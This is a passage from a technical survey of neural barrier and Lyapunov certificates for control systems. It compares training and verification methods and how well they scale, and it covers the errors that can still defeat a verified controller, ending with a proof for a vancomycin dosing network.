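| Inverted pendulum | 2 | trained jointly | 5 minutes | 3,944 |
| Lorenz system (chaotic without control) | 3 | trained jointly | 3.9 hours | 68,502 |
| XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | trained jointly | 23 hours | 167,411 |

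An earlier method, which trains on samples and checks cells afterwards, ran out of memory on the linear system with three state variables, at about 434,000 cells. It was faster on the pendulum with a given controller (129 against 423 seconds), but used five times as many cells.

The limit of five state variables applies only to systems with a given controller. Joint training handled systems with up to three, and its controller for the Lorenz system was linear. The aircraft controller had a hidden layer of 64 neurons and had to move the aircraft from near-hover to forward flight. All the jointly trained controllers reached the goal in every simulated run.

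The gap between the guaranteed 95% and the simulated 100% could come from loose certificates or from too few simulations. A stronger guarantee needs a steeper certificate. For 99.9%, V has to rise from 1 on the initial set to 1,000 on the unsafe set, which probably makes its bounds looser. The paper suggests starting with a low probability and raising it in steps, retraining each time.

### Certified training of stable controllers

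The largest reported gains come from work on stability. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) train a controller and a Lyapunov function V together for discrete-time systems. They fix a box of states and a level ρ. Every state in the box must either have V ≥ ρ, which puts it outside the certified region, or lead to a next state that is still in the box and where V is lower by at least a fixed fraction.

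They measure the violation at a state as the smaller of ρ − V and the amount by which the next state fails the other requirements. Training lowers the upper bound on this number over each cell, which it can do by improving the controller or by raising V until the cell lies outside the region. An extra loss term keeps the region from shrinking to almost nothing by sampling random states from the box and penalising those outside the region if too few lie inside.

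Training starts with a coarse grid of cells covering the box. After each pass through the data, it halves every cell whose bound is still positive, trying each state variable and splitting along the one that gives the lowest loss on the two halves. Another loss term penalizes the worst actual violation that gradient steps find in each cell. This removes most real violations early, while the bounds are still too loose to help much.

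Shi and colleagues do not wait for every cell to pass. Between 94% and 99.9993% of the cells had passed when training ended, and α,β-CROWN then split the remaining ones until it had a complete proof. They changed the verifier so that it could start from the cells produced in training. They compared the results with an earlier counterexample-guided method for the same systems:

| System | State variables | Verification time, earlier method | Verification time, certified training | Region, earlier method | Region, certified training |
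|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 25 seconds | 2.2 seconds | 187 | 458 |
| Path tracking, small torque | 2 | 34 seconds | 3.6 seconds | 10.5 | 14.0 |
| Planar quadrotor, full state known | 6 | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds | 3.3 | 54 |
| Planar quadrotor, state estimated from measurements | 8 | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

On the largest system, verification was more than 11 times faster and the region was 164 times larger by volume. In eight dimensions, that corresponds to a region about 1.9 times as wide along each axis. The larger region still fills only about 0.1% of the box.

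The faster verification on this system depended on reusing the training cells. Without them, α,β-CROWN had not finished after 12 hours, which is longer than the earlier method needed for its much smaller region. Reuse mattered less on the quadrotor whose state is known, where verification without the training cells took 144 seconds, still far below 1.1 hours.

Certified training took longer than the earlier method's training on many of the systems. Its total time, including verification, was lowest only on the largest system, where training took 2 hours and verification took 0.8 hours. For the smaller systems, the main benefit of certified training is therefore the larger region.

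### What carries over from stability to safety

The training technique carries over to barrier functions almost unchanged. For a discrete-time barrier function, training could penalise the smaller of −B(x) and B(x⁺) − (1 − γ)B(x), where x⁺ is the next state, and add one term each for the initial and unsafe sets. The cell splitting, the search for real violations, the region term and the reuse of cells would work the same way. A barrier function would also avoid the trouble Lyapunov proofs have near the equilibrium.

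The gains may not be as large for barrier functions as for Lyapunov functions. Training a Lyapunov function can start with a small region around the equilibrium, where the closed loop is nearly linear, and expand it. The region defined by a barrier function has to contain the whole initial set and exclude every unsafe state before it proves anything. If the initial set reaches close to the unsafe states, training cannot make the problem easier by shrinking the region.

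Shi and colleagues work in discrete time, so they only have to bound values of V, while a continuous-time barrier function also needs the looser bounds on the Lie derivative. They expect the method to apply to other safety properties, but they tested only stability.

None of these experiments uses a bound-based loss to train a controller together with an ordinary barrier function in continuous time without noise. The closest is joint training under noise, where the certificate also proves that the system reaches the goal, so it must decrease almost everywhere, whereas a barrier function must decrease only at the boundary. The ordinary barrier problem should therefore be easier for the same number of state variables, but an experiment is needed to determine by how much.

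### When the extra cost pays off

Bound-based training works best when the networks are already nearly valid. Early in training, the cells are large and the bounds are loose, so much of the loss comes from loose bounds instead of real violations. Lowering this loss pushes the weights towards functions that are easy to bound, which tend to be flatter and simpler than the task requires. All three methods that train on bounds account for this. Set-based training first fits B to a simple bump around the initial set for ten passes. *Training with Hard Constraints* recommends starting from networks trained on samples, and Shi and colleagues run their search for real violations alongside the bounds.

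The pressure towards simple functions can persist beyond the start of training. On the linear system with four state variables, a flat certificate exists, and larger networks could nearly represent it. They still failed more often than the flat network, so the extra layers made the bounds or the training worse and added nothing useful. For a jointly trained controller, this pressure can waste actuator force, as the gain k did in the scalar example, or leave a smaller region.

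Memory is less of a problem than computing time, even with millions of cells. For the quadrotor with six state variables, the number of cells grew from about 46,000 to 29 million during training. Each cell needs two numbers per state variable, so at four bytes per number, storing them all takes about 1.4 gigabytes. Shi and colleagues never reached their memory limit. But bounds must be computed on every cell in every pass, and with noise this led to the 23-hour run for three state variables.

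In return, set-based training leads to fewer failed verification rounds. On the linear system with eight state variables, Fossil needed 17 rounds of training and solving on average, and a fifth of its runs still failed. On the system with the exponential term, Fossil needed only 1.1 rounds on average, so the 1,800 passes of set-based training had few failed rounds to prevent.

A bound-based loss that stops decreasing before it reaches zero is also harder to interpret than a counterexample. The cells may be too large, the network may be too small, or no certificate may exist. The algorithm in *Training with Hard Constraints* returns "UNSAT" when it reaches its compute limit, but this doesn't prove that the conditions are unsatisfiable. A counterexample-guided loop at least returns a state where the engineer can examine the controller's behavior.

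An engineer training a controller with a barrier function should begin with the sampled loss and a few rounds of counterexamples. If the verifier keeps running out of time on controller-barrier pairs for which it finds no real violation, the bounds are probably the problem, and switching to the bound-based loss is worth the extra training time. The final proof should then start from the cells used in training.

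## How large a system can be handled?

Papers on neural certificates often describe how large a system a method can handle by the number of state variables alone. *Training with Hard Constraints* reports ten for the sampling method, five for a full proof with a given controller, and three when training must also produce the controller.

For the largest system that each method handled, the table therefore lists separately the number of state variables, the size of the network, the kind of guarantee, and whether training produced the controller as well as the barrier function. "Proof" means that the conditions hold at every state in the domain. The times come from different computers, so only large differences are meaningful.

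| Method | Largest system | State variables | Certificate network | Guarantee | Controller trained too? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, SMT solver | Academic test system | 3 | 1 layer of 10 neurons (for the car) | Proof | Yes | 2 hours |
| Mandal and colleagues, Marabou | Spacecraft docking, linear | 4 | 2 layers of 30 | Proof, discrete time | Yes | 1.2 to 2.3 hours |
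| Zhang and colleagues, exact check of 2023 | Spacecraft, linear | 6 | 3 layers of 32 | Proof | No | Almost 4 hours |
| SEEV | Linear system | 8 | 4 layers of 8 (for the six-variable spacecraft) | Proof | No | 22 seconds |
| Vertovec and colleagues, bound propagation | Cart-pole | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | Proof | No | 36 minutes |
| *Set-Based Training* | Pendulum-like benchmark | 9 | 1 linear layer, no hidden neurons | Proof | No | 1 second |
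| *Training with Hard Constraints*, bound-based | Linear drift with noise | 5 | Smooth network | Proof of a 95% chance of success | No | 32 hours |
| *Training with Hard Constraints*, bound-based | Tilt-rotor aircraft with noise | 3 | Smooth network | Proof of a 95% chance of success | Yes | 23 hours |
| *Training with Hard Constraints*, sampling | Linear drift with noise | 10 | Smooth network | Probabilistic: conditions may fail on 0.013% of states | No | 94 seconds |
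| Shi and colleagues, certified training | Planar quadrotor with estimated state | 8 | Lyapunov network | Proof of stability, not safety | Yes | 2.8 hours |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues, contraction | Quadrotor | 10 | Neural metric | Proof of contraction, not safety | Yes | Under 10 minutes |
| *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* | Oscillator network | 13,659 | Monotone network | Proof if the system is monotone, discrete time | Yes | 13 minutes |

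Liu and colleagues' quadcopter also has ten state variables, but it is not in the table because they tested its barrier function only on samples.

### Why the number of cells explodes

A verifier can prove a condition on a cell only if the error in its bounds is smaller than the margin by which the condition holds. The error depends on the cell's width along every axis, so if the margin requires cells a tenth as wide as the domain, a system with n state variables needs 10ⁿ cells. The number of points in the margin argument's sample grid also grows exponentially with n.

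*Training with Hard Constraints* measured this growth on one family of systems, whose equations keep the same form as variables are added. The proof used 607 cells for two variables and 342,208 for five, so each extra variable multiplied the count by about 8 on average. The proof time rose faster, from 14 seconds to 32 hours, or about 20-fold per variable, because each cell also took longer. At that rate, a proof for six variables would take almost four weeks.

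Checking only the boundary of the region saves a smaller share of the work as the dimension grows. Suppose the region is a cube divided into ten pieces along each axis. In two dimensions, 36 of the 100 cells touch the boundary. In six dimensions, 74% of the million cells do, and in ten dimensions, 89% do.

Tighter bounds slow the growth in the number of cells but don't stop it. The error of interval bounds shrinks in proportion to the width of the cell, while the error of linear bounds on a smooth function shrinks with the square of the width. Suppose both errors are 1 on the whole domain and the margin is 0.01. Interval bounds then need cells a hundredth as wide as the domain, and linear bounds need cells a tenth as wide. With four state variables, that makes 100 million cells for interval bounds and 10,000 for linear ones. With eight variables, linear bounds also need 100 million. In this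 example, linear bounds double the number of variables that can be handled with a given number of cells, but each additional variable still requires ten times as many cells, so a slightly faster computer would not make room for another.

### Larger networks are easier to handle

A larger network takes longer to verify on each cell, but adds no new axis to split. Two of the systems that Vertovec and colleagues benchmarked have two state variables each, but their barrier networks have about 4,400 and 66,000 weights. The verifier spent about 1.2 milliseconds per cell on the small network and 16 on the large one, which has 15 times as many weights, so the time per cell grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. The large network also needed six times as many cells, but the network may not be the only reason, because the two systems differ.

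The cart-pole's barrier network is almost the same size as the small one, but the cart-pole has four state variables, which led to three million cells, over 2,000 times as many.

Bound propagation has an advantage on larger networks because an exact check has to go through the linear pieces of a ReLU network, and their number can grow very quickly with the number of neurons. But larger networks can loosen the propagated bounds, because each layer adds error, and the verifier then has to split the problem into more parts.

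### Nine variables, two of which matter

*Set-Based Training* handled a system with nine state variables in about a second. For its systems with six to nine variables, it split the enclosure of the zero-level set along only two axes, so adding variables did not multiply the number of pieces.

The nine-variable system makes clear why so little splitting was enough. Its first variable, x₁, grows at a rate close to 1, and the other eight form four pendulum-like pairs, starting with dx₂/dt = x₃. No variable exceeds 0.3 in size. Initial states have x₂ ≥ −0.2 and x₁ between −0.3 and 0. Unsafe states have x₂ ≤ −0.25 and x₁ between −0.2 and −0.15. Then take

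B = −x₂ − 0.32x₁ − 0.297.

On initial states, B is at most 0.2 + 0.096 − 0.297 = −0.001. On unsafe states, it is at least 0.25 + 0.048 − 0.297 = 0.001. Its Lie derivative is −x₃ minus 0.32 times the rate of x₁. Since −x₃ is at most 0.3 and the rate of x₁ is at least 0.976 in this domain, B decreases everywhere at a rate of at least 0.012. B is therefore a valid barrier function that uses only two of the nine variables and can be checked by hand.

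The paper describes its method as having polynomial complexity. One training pass does take time polynomial in the number of variables, but the formula also includes the number of shapes that enclose the zero-level set, which the paper takes as given. For a barrier function that bends in all nine directions, the exponential growth would appear in that number.

### Monotone systems

A discrete-time system is monotone if raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. One example is a ring of n water tanks. At each step, a tank keeps half of its water, passes 30% to the next tank, loses the rest through a drain and receives an inflow of 0.1. A tank overflows if its level exceeds 1.

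If every tank is at 0.9, the next level is 0.45 + 0.27 + 0.1 = 0.82 in every tank. Because the system is monotone, any state with all levels at or below 0.9 leads to levels of at most 0.82. This single evaluation therefore proves that if all tanks start at or below 0.9, none ever rises above it, whether there are three tanks or 3,000.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* generalises this argument. The unsafe set must be upper-closed, meaning that raising the variables of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe, as with overflowing tanks. The paper proves that a monotone system with such an unsafe set is safe if and only if it has a monotone barrier function. If the function exists, the system is safe by the ordinary barrier argument. Conversely, if the system is safe, a barrier function can be built from the set of states that are reachable or lie below a reachable state. This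 set contains no unsafe states, since an unsafe state below a reachable one would make the reachable one unsafe too. A function that is low on this set and high elsewhere is monotone and satisfies the barrier conditions.

With a monotone B and a box-shaped cell, the check needs only two corners. If B ≤ 0 at the lowest corner, then B must also be at most zero one step after the highest corner. To see why this covers the whole cell, take any state x in it with B(x) ≤ 0:

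1. The lowest corner lies below x, so B ≤ 0 there as well, and the condition applies.
2. The state after x lies below the state after the highest corner, so B ≤ 0 there too.

The number of corners to check per cell doesn't depend on n, but the number of cells can. A traffic model with two state variables failed with four cells and needed 103,000 after refinement. The large results avoid refinement by using a K-inductive condition, which looks further ahead and lets B rise above zero only if it was already above zero at some point in the previous K steps. In every result the paper reports, the number of samples equals n + 1 + 3K, which is 13,666 for the oscillator network with K = 2. This formula fits a cover with one cell for the permitted region, one for the initial states, and one for each variable that could exceed its limit.

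The amount of computation therefore depends heavily on K. A model of ribosomes moving along a strand of genetic material, with 1,000 state variables and K = 5,000, took 3.9 hours, while the much larger oscillator network took 13 minutes. A 1,000-variable traffic network with K = 50,000 took nine minutes. In that test, the inflow of cars was treated as a disturbance and no controller was trained.

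The oscillator result includes a trained controller, but monotonicity makes the control problem nearly trivial. Raising an input never lowers the next state, and the unsafe states are the high ones, so if any controller keeps the system safe, holding every input at its minimum does too. The method also requires the controller to be monotone, meaning that the control inputs it chooses may never fall when the state rises. This excludes ordinary feedback, which lowers the input as the state rises.

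The car in its lane violates both assumptions. It is unsafe too far to the left or right, so the unsafe set is not upper-closed. With the steering u = y/16 + θ, a larger y leads to a smaller θ at the next step, so the closed loop isn't monotone either.

The paper calls the restriction to monotone systems mild because any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. The usual embedding, which tracks an upper and a lower limit for each variable, can lack the property that needs proving even when the original system has it. One example is x₁⁺ = 0.6x₁ − 0.6x₂ and x₂⁺ = 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂, where the plus sign marks the next state. Each step turns the state by 45 degrees and shortens it by 15%, so every trajectory converges to zero. But if both variables start between −1 and 1, their separate limits are ±1.2 after one step and ±1.44 after two, and they keep growing, so the embedded system is unstable.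 All the paper's benchmarks are monotone without embedding.

Finally, the method uses only a simulator, not the equations, so it cannot confirm that the system is monotone. An engineer has to know this from the physics, as with tanks or traffic, and the proof is invalid if the assumption fails anywhere.

### Systems made of many parts

A platoon of 50 cars with two state variables each has 100 variables, far too many for a single barrier function. But each car reacts only to the cars near it. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, give every agent its own barrier function, whose inputs are the agent's state and the states of a limited number of neighbours within sensing range. In the sign convention used here, agent i must satisfy

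dBᵢ/dt ≤ the sum of μᵢⱼBⱼ over itself and its neighbours,

where the weights μᵢⱼ between different agents are never negative.

Suppose every agent is inside its own region and agent i reaches its boundary. Then Bᵢ = 0 and every Bⱼ is at most zero, so the right-hand side is at most zero and Bᵢ cannot rise. Therefore, if all agents start in their safe regions, none of them leaves.

The weights let agents help one another. For example, suppose car 1 has B₁ = −0.4, with weights of −1 on B₁ and 0.5 on B₂. If car 2 has plenty of room, with B₂ = −0.8, then B₁ may rise at a rate of at most 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so car 1 must keep its margin. If car 2 is at its limit, with B₂ = 0, then B₁ may rise at up to 0.4, so car 1 may use some of its margin to make room for car 2.

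Zhou and colleagues also certify that the agents reach their goals, with one Lyapunov function per agent. Unlike the safety condition, this part needs a check on the whole system. The weights form a matrix whose eigenvalues must all have negative real parts. For two agents, with −1 on the diagonal and a coupling of 0.5, the eigenvalues are −0.5 and −1.5, so the check passes. With a coupling of 1.2, one eigenvalue is 0.2, and the argument fails even though each agent is stable alone. The matrix has one row per agent, so the check is quick even for thousands of agents.

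The difficult proof now involves only nearby cars. If each car observes one car ahead and one behind, its condition contains the barrier values of those two neighbours, which in turn depend on their own neighbours. The full condition therefore involves five cars and ten variables, however long the platoon is. That is down from 100 variables, but still more than in any barrier proof in the table that doesn't use monotonicity.

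Where agents have identical dynamics and matching neighbourhoods, Zhou and colleagues reuse the same controller and certificate, so one proof covers many agents. They start with a controller trained by reinforcement learning or by imitating a classical design, then correct it with counterexamples while penalising departures from the original. They tested the method on simulated robot teams and vehicle platoons.

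When a new car comes into range and displaces another from the list of neighbours, the input to Bᵢ jumps, so Bᵢ itself may jump. A condition on the rate of change does not rule this out, so a complete proof also has to cover the switch.

### Barrier functions shared between agents

In a graph neural network, each agent is a node linked to the agents within its range, and the network computes the agent's barrier value from its neighbours' relative positions and speeds. All agents use the same weights, so a network trained with a few agents can run unchanged with a thousand.

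A controller can run on a large system without having been proved safe. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier method that combines a neural graph control barrier function with an existing controller, and write that it lacks formal performance verification. By their account, then, the claims made for it on large teams rest on training samples and simulation.

If agents share weights, a proof for one neighbourhood could in principle cover every agent with a neighbourhood of that kind. But that first proof is still hard to produce. A drone and its three neighbours, with six state variables each, already give 24 variables, far more than any general verifier in the table handles.

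Evidence from sampled tests also weakens as the team grows. Suppose tests show that each agent avoids collisions in 99.9% of runs, and that failures are independent. Then about 99% of runs with ten agents are free of collisions, but only about 37% of runs with 1,000 agents are.

### A ten-variable region from contraction

The largest jointly trained proof without monotonicity uses a different kind of certificate. Harapanahalli and colleagues train a controller together with a metric, a measure of distance that can vary from state to state, and prove that the distance between any two trajectories in a region shrinks exponentially. For a full quadrotor model with ten state variables, they obtained the controller, metric and verified region in under ten minutes of training, excluding compilation time.

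Harapanahalli and colleagues verify a whole box of states at once. Bound propagation gives a range for every entry of a matrix that depends on the state, and the proof must cover every matrix within those ranges. A ten-by-ten matrix has 100 entries, so the ranges have 2¹⁰⁰ corners, but the form they chose needs only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corner checks. A graphics processor does these in parallel. The number of checks still doubles with each added variable, reaching about a million for 20 variables.

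A single box works because contraction can hold with a margin around an operating point. Near hover, a well-controlled quadrotor behaves almost linearly, and a strict inequality that holds at one state also holds on some box around it. The wider that box, the more useful the result. A barrier function lacks this easy starting point because its region must contain every initial state.

The two can still be combined. Suppose the quadrotor's distance d to a fixed hover point shrinks at a rate of at least 0.5d. Let B = d² − 0.04. At the boundary, where d = 0.2, B falls at a rate of at least 2 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.04. If the states with d ≤ 0.2 lie well inside the verified region and include all initial states but no unsafe ones, then B is a valid barrier function in ten dimensions. This only suits tasks in which the system settles at a point or follows a planned path. Barrier functions made from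 Lyapunov functions have the same limitation.

The result suggests that, for barrier functions in general, bound propagation can handle ten variables when the condition holds by a wide margin and very few cells can cover the region. Near the limit of what a controller can do, the margin is thin and the number of cells grows again.

### Better verifiers or special structure?

Vertovec and colleagues' 300-fold speedup over dReal allowed networks with hundreds of neurons, but it allows few extra state variables. If each extra variable multiplies the time by 20, as in the measured family above, the speedup allows about two more. The number of cells grew 119-fold from the aircraft, with three variables, to the cart-pole, with four, and if the time grows at that rate, the speedup allows only about one more.

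The jump from ten variables to thousands comes from monotonicity, not from a better verifier. The method evaluates the barrier function B at corners and runs the simulator. Limited sensing range and identical agents similarly help with interconnected systems, and linear dynamics explain much of how SEEV reached eight variables.

Even for a single program, the number of variables can be a poor guide to which systems it can handle. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* tested Fossil 2.0 on a model of interacting populations. Fossil took 48 seconds with two populations and found no proof within 12 hours with three. In the experiments of *Set-Based Training*, it solved the nine-variable system in every run, in under two seconds on average. Much of this difference is because the nine-variable system has a flat barrier function.

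A claim that a method scales is most informative when researchers enlarge one problem and keep everything else the same. The bound-based method took 14 seconds with two variables and 32 hours with five. On the population model, the monotone method took 5 seconds with two variables and 10 seconds with 100. Both results are valid, but the second applies only to systems in which raising one variable never lowers another.

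Most robots and vehicles fail that test. For them, the largest noise-free case in the table with a proof covering both a barrier condition and a controller trained with it has four state variables and linear dynamics.

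## What can still go wrong after a barrier function has been verified?

A machine with a verified barrier function can still become unsafe, because the proof is about a mathematical model and the machine may behave differently. For a closed-loop system dx/dt = f(x, π(x)), the proof assumes that:

- the equations f describe the motion exactly
- the controller updates its input continuously
- the controller knows the true state
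- the computer evaluates the controller exactly, and the verifier contains no errors
- the state stays in the domain X_D, and the unsafe set X_U contains every real hazard.

Engineers can relax most of these assumptions by requiring the barrier condition to hold with a margin, but this usually shrinks the certified region or makes verification take longer.

### Errors in the equations

Suppose the machine really follows dx/dt = f(x, π(x)) + d, where d is an unknown error of length at most ε. Then

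dB/dt = ∇B · f(x, π(x)) + ∇B · d ≤ ∇B · f(x, π(x)) + ε‖∇B‖,

because a dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths. The region therefore stays invariant if

∇B · f(x, π(x)) < −ε‖∇B‖ wherever B = 0.

The error consumes a margin of ε‖∇B‖. Multiplying B by a constant doesn't help, since both sides grow by the same factor.

For the tilted lane ellipse with steering u = y/16 + θ, B falls most slowly near y = 4.1, θ = −0.13, at a rate of about 0.096. A crosswind that pushes the car sideways at speed w adds about 0.5w to B's rate of change there. The ellipse therefore stays invariant for crosswinds of up to about 0.19, or 19% of the car's forward speed. With w = 0.35, the car drifts out of the lane and settles at y = 5.7, even though the original proof contains no mistake.

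Training can create the margin by adding ε‖∇B‖ to the derivative term of the loss. In discrete time, Shakhesi and colleagues require the margin L_B·w described earlier, and their verifier must also prove that L_B bounds the steepness of B.

Better training cannot recover all of the lost region. For dx/dt = x + u + d with |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ ε, no controller can reliably hold the state at any |x| above 1 − ε. An error of ε = 0.2 therefore removes a fifth of the interval |x| ≤ 1.

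### Dynamics learned from data

If a system's equations are unknown, an engineer can estimate them from recordings and verify the barrier function on the estimate. The method in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* needs only one recorded trajectory. It assumes that the next state is a weighted sum of terms from a known list, called a dictionary, and computes the weights from the readings. For example, if the dictionary contains x and x³, the successive readings 2, 1.4 and 1.2656 give x⁺ = 1.1x − 0.1x³, where x⁺ is the next state. An SMT solver can then check a barrier certificate against this formula.

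The result is exact only if the readings are free of noise and the dictionary contains every term of the true dynamics. The same three readings also fit x⁺ = 1.38x − 0.34x². The cubic formula keeps every state between −2 and 2 inside that interval, but this quadratic one sends x = −2 to −4.12. For the next reading, the cubic predicts 1.189 and the quadratic predicts 1.202. An exact reading would distinguish them, but a sensor error of 0.01 could hide the difference.

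Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, handle noisy readings by requiring their condition to hold for every model consistent with the data. They train a controller and a Lyapunov function V together, and their condition has the form

2N + αa² + b²/α < 0.

N is the rate of change of V under the estimated model. The number a grows with the noise and the steepness of V, and b is large at states where the data give little information about the active terms. At any one state, the best choice of α is b/a, which reduces the condition to N < −ab. The same α must be used at all states, so the margin needed to allow for data error is usually larger than ab. Training adjusts α along with the network weights.

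Repeating the same experiment does not reduce this margin if we know only a worst-case limit on the noise in each reading. Quadrupling the readings halves b but doubles the bound on the total noise, and so doubles a. Readings from more varied states do reduce the margin. The theorem covers stability, but its algebra bounds the product of a gradient and an uncertain velocity, so it would also apply to a barrier function on its zero-level set.

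When the learned model is a neural network, the bound on its error plays the role of ε. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, compute proven bounds of this kind and treat them as disturbances. *Neural Barriers* (2026) derives a probabilistic bound from state estimates. If two successive estimates both lie within q of the true states with a probability of at least 95%, say, the model error is at most

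L/2 + (L_h + 2)q

with at least the same probability. Here L limits how fast the error changes between readings, and L_h limits the steepness of the learned model. The term L/2 remains even with perfect estimates, because two readings reveal only the average error between them.

### Inputs held between updates

A barrier function verified in continuous time can fail when a digital controller holds each input constant until the next update. Take the system dx/dt = x + u with u = −21x and B = x² − 1.21. In continuous time, dx/dt = −20x and B falls at a rate of about 48 at the boundary. Despite this margin, a computer that updates ten times per second can drive the state out of the region B ≤ 0. If it reads x = 1.1, it holds u = −23.1 for 0.1 seconds and the state overshoots to −1.214. The state then changes sign at every update, and its magnitude grows by about 10% each time.

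A correction for sampling requires the condition to hold with enough margin to last until the next update. Write the condition as c(x, u) ≤ 0, where c = ∇B · f(x, u) + αB. Suppose that c changes by at most L_c per unit of distance while u is fixed, and that the state moves at a speed of at most M. During an interval Δt, c can then rise by at most L_c·M·Δt, so it is enough to require

c(x, u) ≤ −L_c·M·Δt

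at each reading. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) uses Lipschitz constants to bound the same drift for systems with several cooperating agents.

The correction can be very conservative. With the gentler controller u = −3x and α = 1, c is at most −1.21 at every reading in the region, L_c is 13.2 and M is 4.4. The formula allows intervals of up to 0.021 seconds, or at least about 48 updates per second, but an exact calculation shows that the region stays invariant for intervals of up to 0.69 seconds.

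It is often better to verify the discrete-time condition on the exact motion over one time step, with the control input held constant. *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) introduces a stricter condition that also covers the time between readings. An engineer can also enlarge the unsafe set to cover this time. If the state changes at a rate of at most M, no state between two readings Δt apart is further than M·Δt/2 from the nearer one. The car moves sideways at a speed of at most 1, so with 20 updates per second, widening the unsafe set by 0.025 in y covers its sideways motion. The heading needs a similar allowance.

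### Measurements instead of states

The controller acts on a measured or estimated state, so it applies π(x + e) instead of π(x), where e is the estimation error. The car's tilted ellipse remains invariant under steering errors of up to about 0.25. With u = y/16 + θ, a heading error of 14 degrees causes a steering error of that size. A steeper controller tolerates much less estimation error. The controller with the narrow dip described earlier has a slope of 25 in the dip, so an error of 0.01 in y changes its steering by 0.25.

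These tolerances don't all hold at once, because every error reduces the same margin. Near y = 4.1, θ = −0.13, that margin is 0.096. A crosswind of 0.1 uses 0.050 of it and a heading error of 0.1 radians uses 0.025, which leaves 0.021 for timing and all other errors.

An engineer can include the estimator in the closed-loop system and verify the combined system instead of assuming a bound on e. The largest quadrotor that Shi and colleagues certified for stability uses estimated states. However, the estimation errors become additional state variables and may double the total number, so verification takes much more computation when the number of cells grows exponentially with that number.

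### Trials on hardware

No published hardware trial seems to have tested a neural controller and barrier function that a verifier had proved valid as a pair. The available trials use neural barrier functions in run-time filters. *CN-CBF* (2026) describes tests on a delivery robot that avoids pedestrians and on a small quadrotor, and *ORN-CBF* (2025) on a ground robot and a quadcopter. On both ground robots, model mismatch and noisy measurements pushed the barrier value slightly to the unsafe side of zero, but a small buffer zone around obstacles prevented collisions.

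The condition dB/dt ≤ −αB can be used to calculate such a buffer. Suppose it holds for the model inside the region and slightly outside it, the model's velocity error is at most ε, and the steepness of B is at most L_B. Then dB/dt ≤ −αB + εL_B on the machine, so B never rises above εL_B/α if the machine starts inside the region. For example, if B is a distance in metres (so L_B = 1), α is 2 per second and the velocity error is at most 0.1 metres per second, a buffer of 5 centimetres is enough.

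This calculation starts from a proof, which the filters in these trials lack. Bhave and Khound (2026) note in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* that nobody verified the function in *CN-CBF*. In *VertexCBF*, Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026) also ran a mobile robot among pedestrians. Their method has no formal error bounds, so they rely on validation after training.

### Rounding and software errors

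Verifiers usually prove facts about a network computed in real arithmetic, and Li and colleagues also describe their checks this way. But computers round, so their results can depend on the order of operations. In double precision, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, but cancelling the two large numbers first gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next.

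Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier can correctly bound a network's output in real-number arithmetic and still fail to bound its output when deployed. They also built classifiers whose behaviour changes with the hardware and software that run them, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable to them.

An engineer can treat accidental rounding in a controller as a small input error. The car tolerates steering errors of 0.25, and rounding in a small network is typically many thousands of times smaller. Rounding matters when the margin is tiny, as in the docking certificates of Mandal and colleagues, which only have to fall by 10⁻⁷ per step from a starting value of up to 1. Neighbouring single-precision numbers just below 1 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. A deliberately manipulated network is more dangerous because its behaviour can change by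 any amount, so it also matters where the network came from. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic as one option, because its rounding error has a known bound.

The verifier can also be wrong. Szász and colleagues cite a 2021 attack on numerical errors in a mixed-integer solver, and say that sound bound-propagation verifiers do not have this weakness. The formulas in those verifiers can still contain mistakes, such as the incorrect bound on tanh in the appendix of Vertovec and colleagues' paper. To catch such errors, the verifier should output a proof that a much simpler program can check, like the sum-of-squares identity for the mass on the track.

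### A drug-dosing controller with a proof in two parts

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) verified a neural network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. Too much of the drug can damage the kidneys, so its concentration in the blood must never exceed a limit C_safe. Every 12 hours, the network chooses a dose based on this concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons.

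In their model, the concentration from a single dose rises to a peak and then falls, and the height of the peak is proportional to the dose. Let p be the peak per unit of dose and f(c) the dose that the network gives at concentration c. The network has to satisfy

c + p·f(c) ≤ C_safe.

Marabou checks this property of the network alone, without any motion. The rest of the proof is an induction over the doses, which Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, confirms:

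1. When the patient takes a dose, the concentration c is at most C_safe.
2. All earlier doses have passed their peaks, so their total contribution can only fall from c.
3. The new dose adds at most p·f(c).
4. The total therefore stays at or below C_safe until the next dose, when the argument repeats.

This proof covers all times between doses, so it needs no sampling correction, but it requires the interval between doses to be at least as long as a dose takes to peak. Uncertainty in the patient model lowers the largest safe dose. If C_safe is 20, c is 14 and p is 0.01, the largest permitted dose is 600. If p might be 10% higher, the largest safe dose is 545.

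Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou or in the translation between the programs could invalidate the proof. They suggest closing this gap by following SMTCoq, which replays a solver's reasoning inside Rocq. They also acknowledge that the patient model treats the body as a single volume and that they did not evaluate the network's dosing performance.

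Their theorem can also undercount the drug in the blood, because its total concentration includes only doses that the controller has given. Any drug present at the start limits the first dose but is missing from the total afterwards. If the network later receives this modelled total instead of a measurement, it can prescribe too much. Adding the initial drug as another decaying term would fix the theorem, and the induction would still work.

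The property also does not rule out underdosing, which can make the treatment fail. A network that prescribed almost no drug to anyone would satisfy the property.

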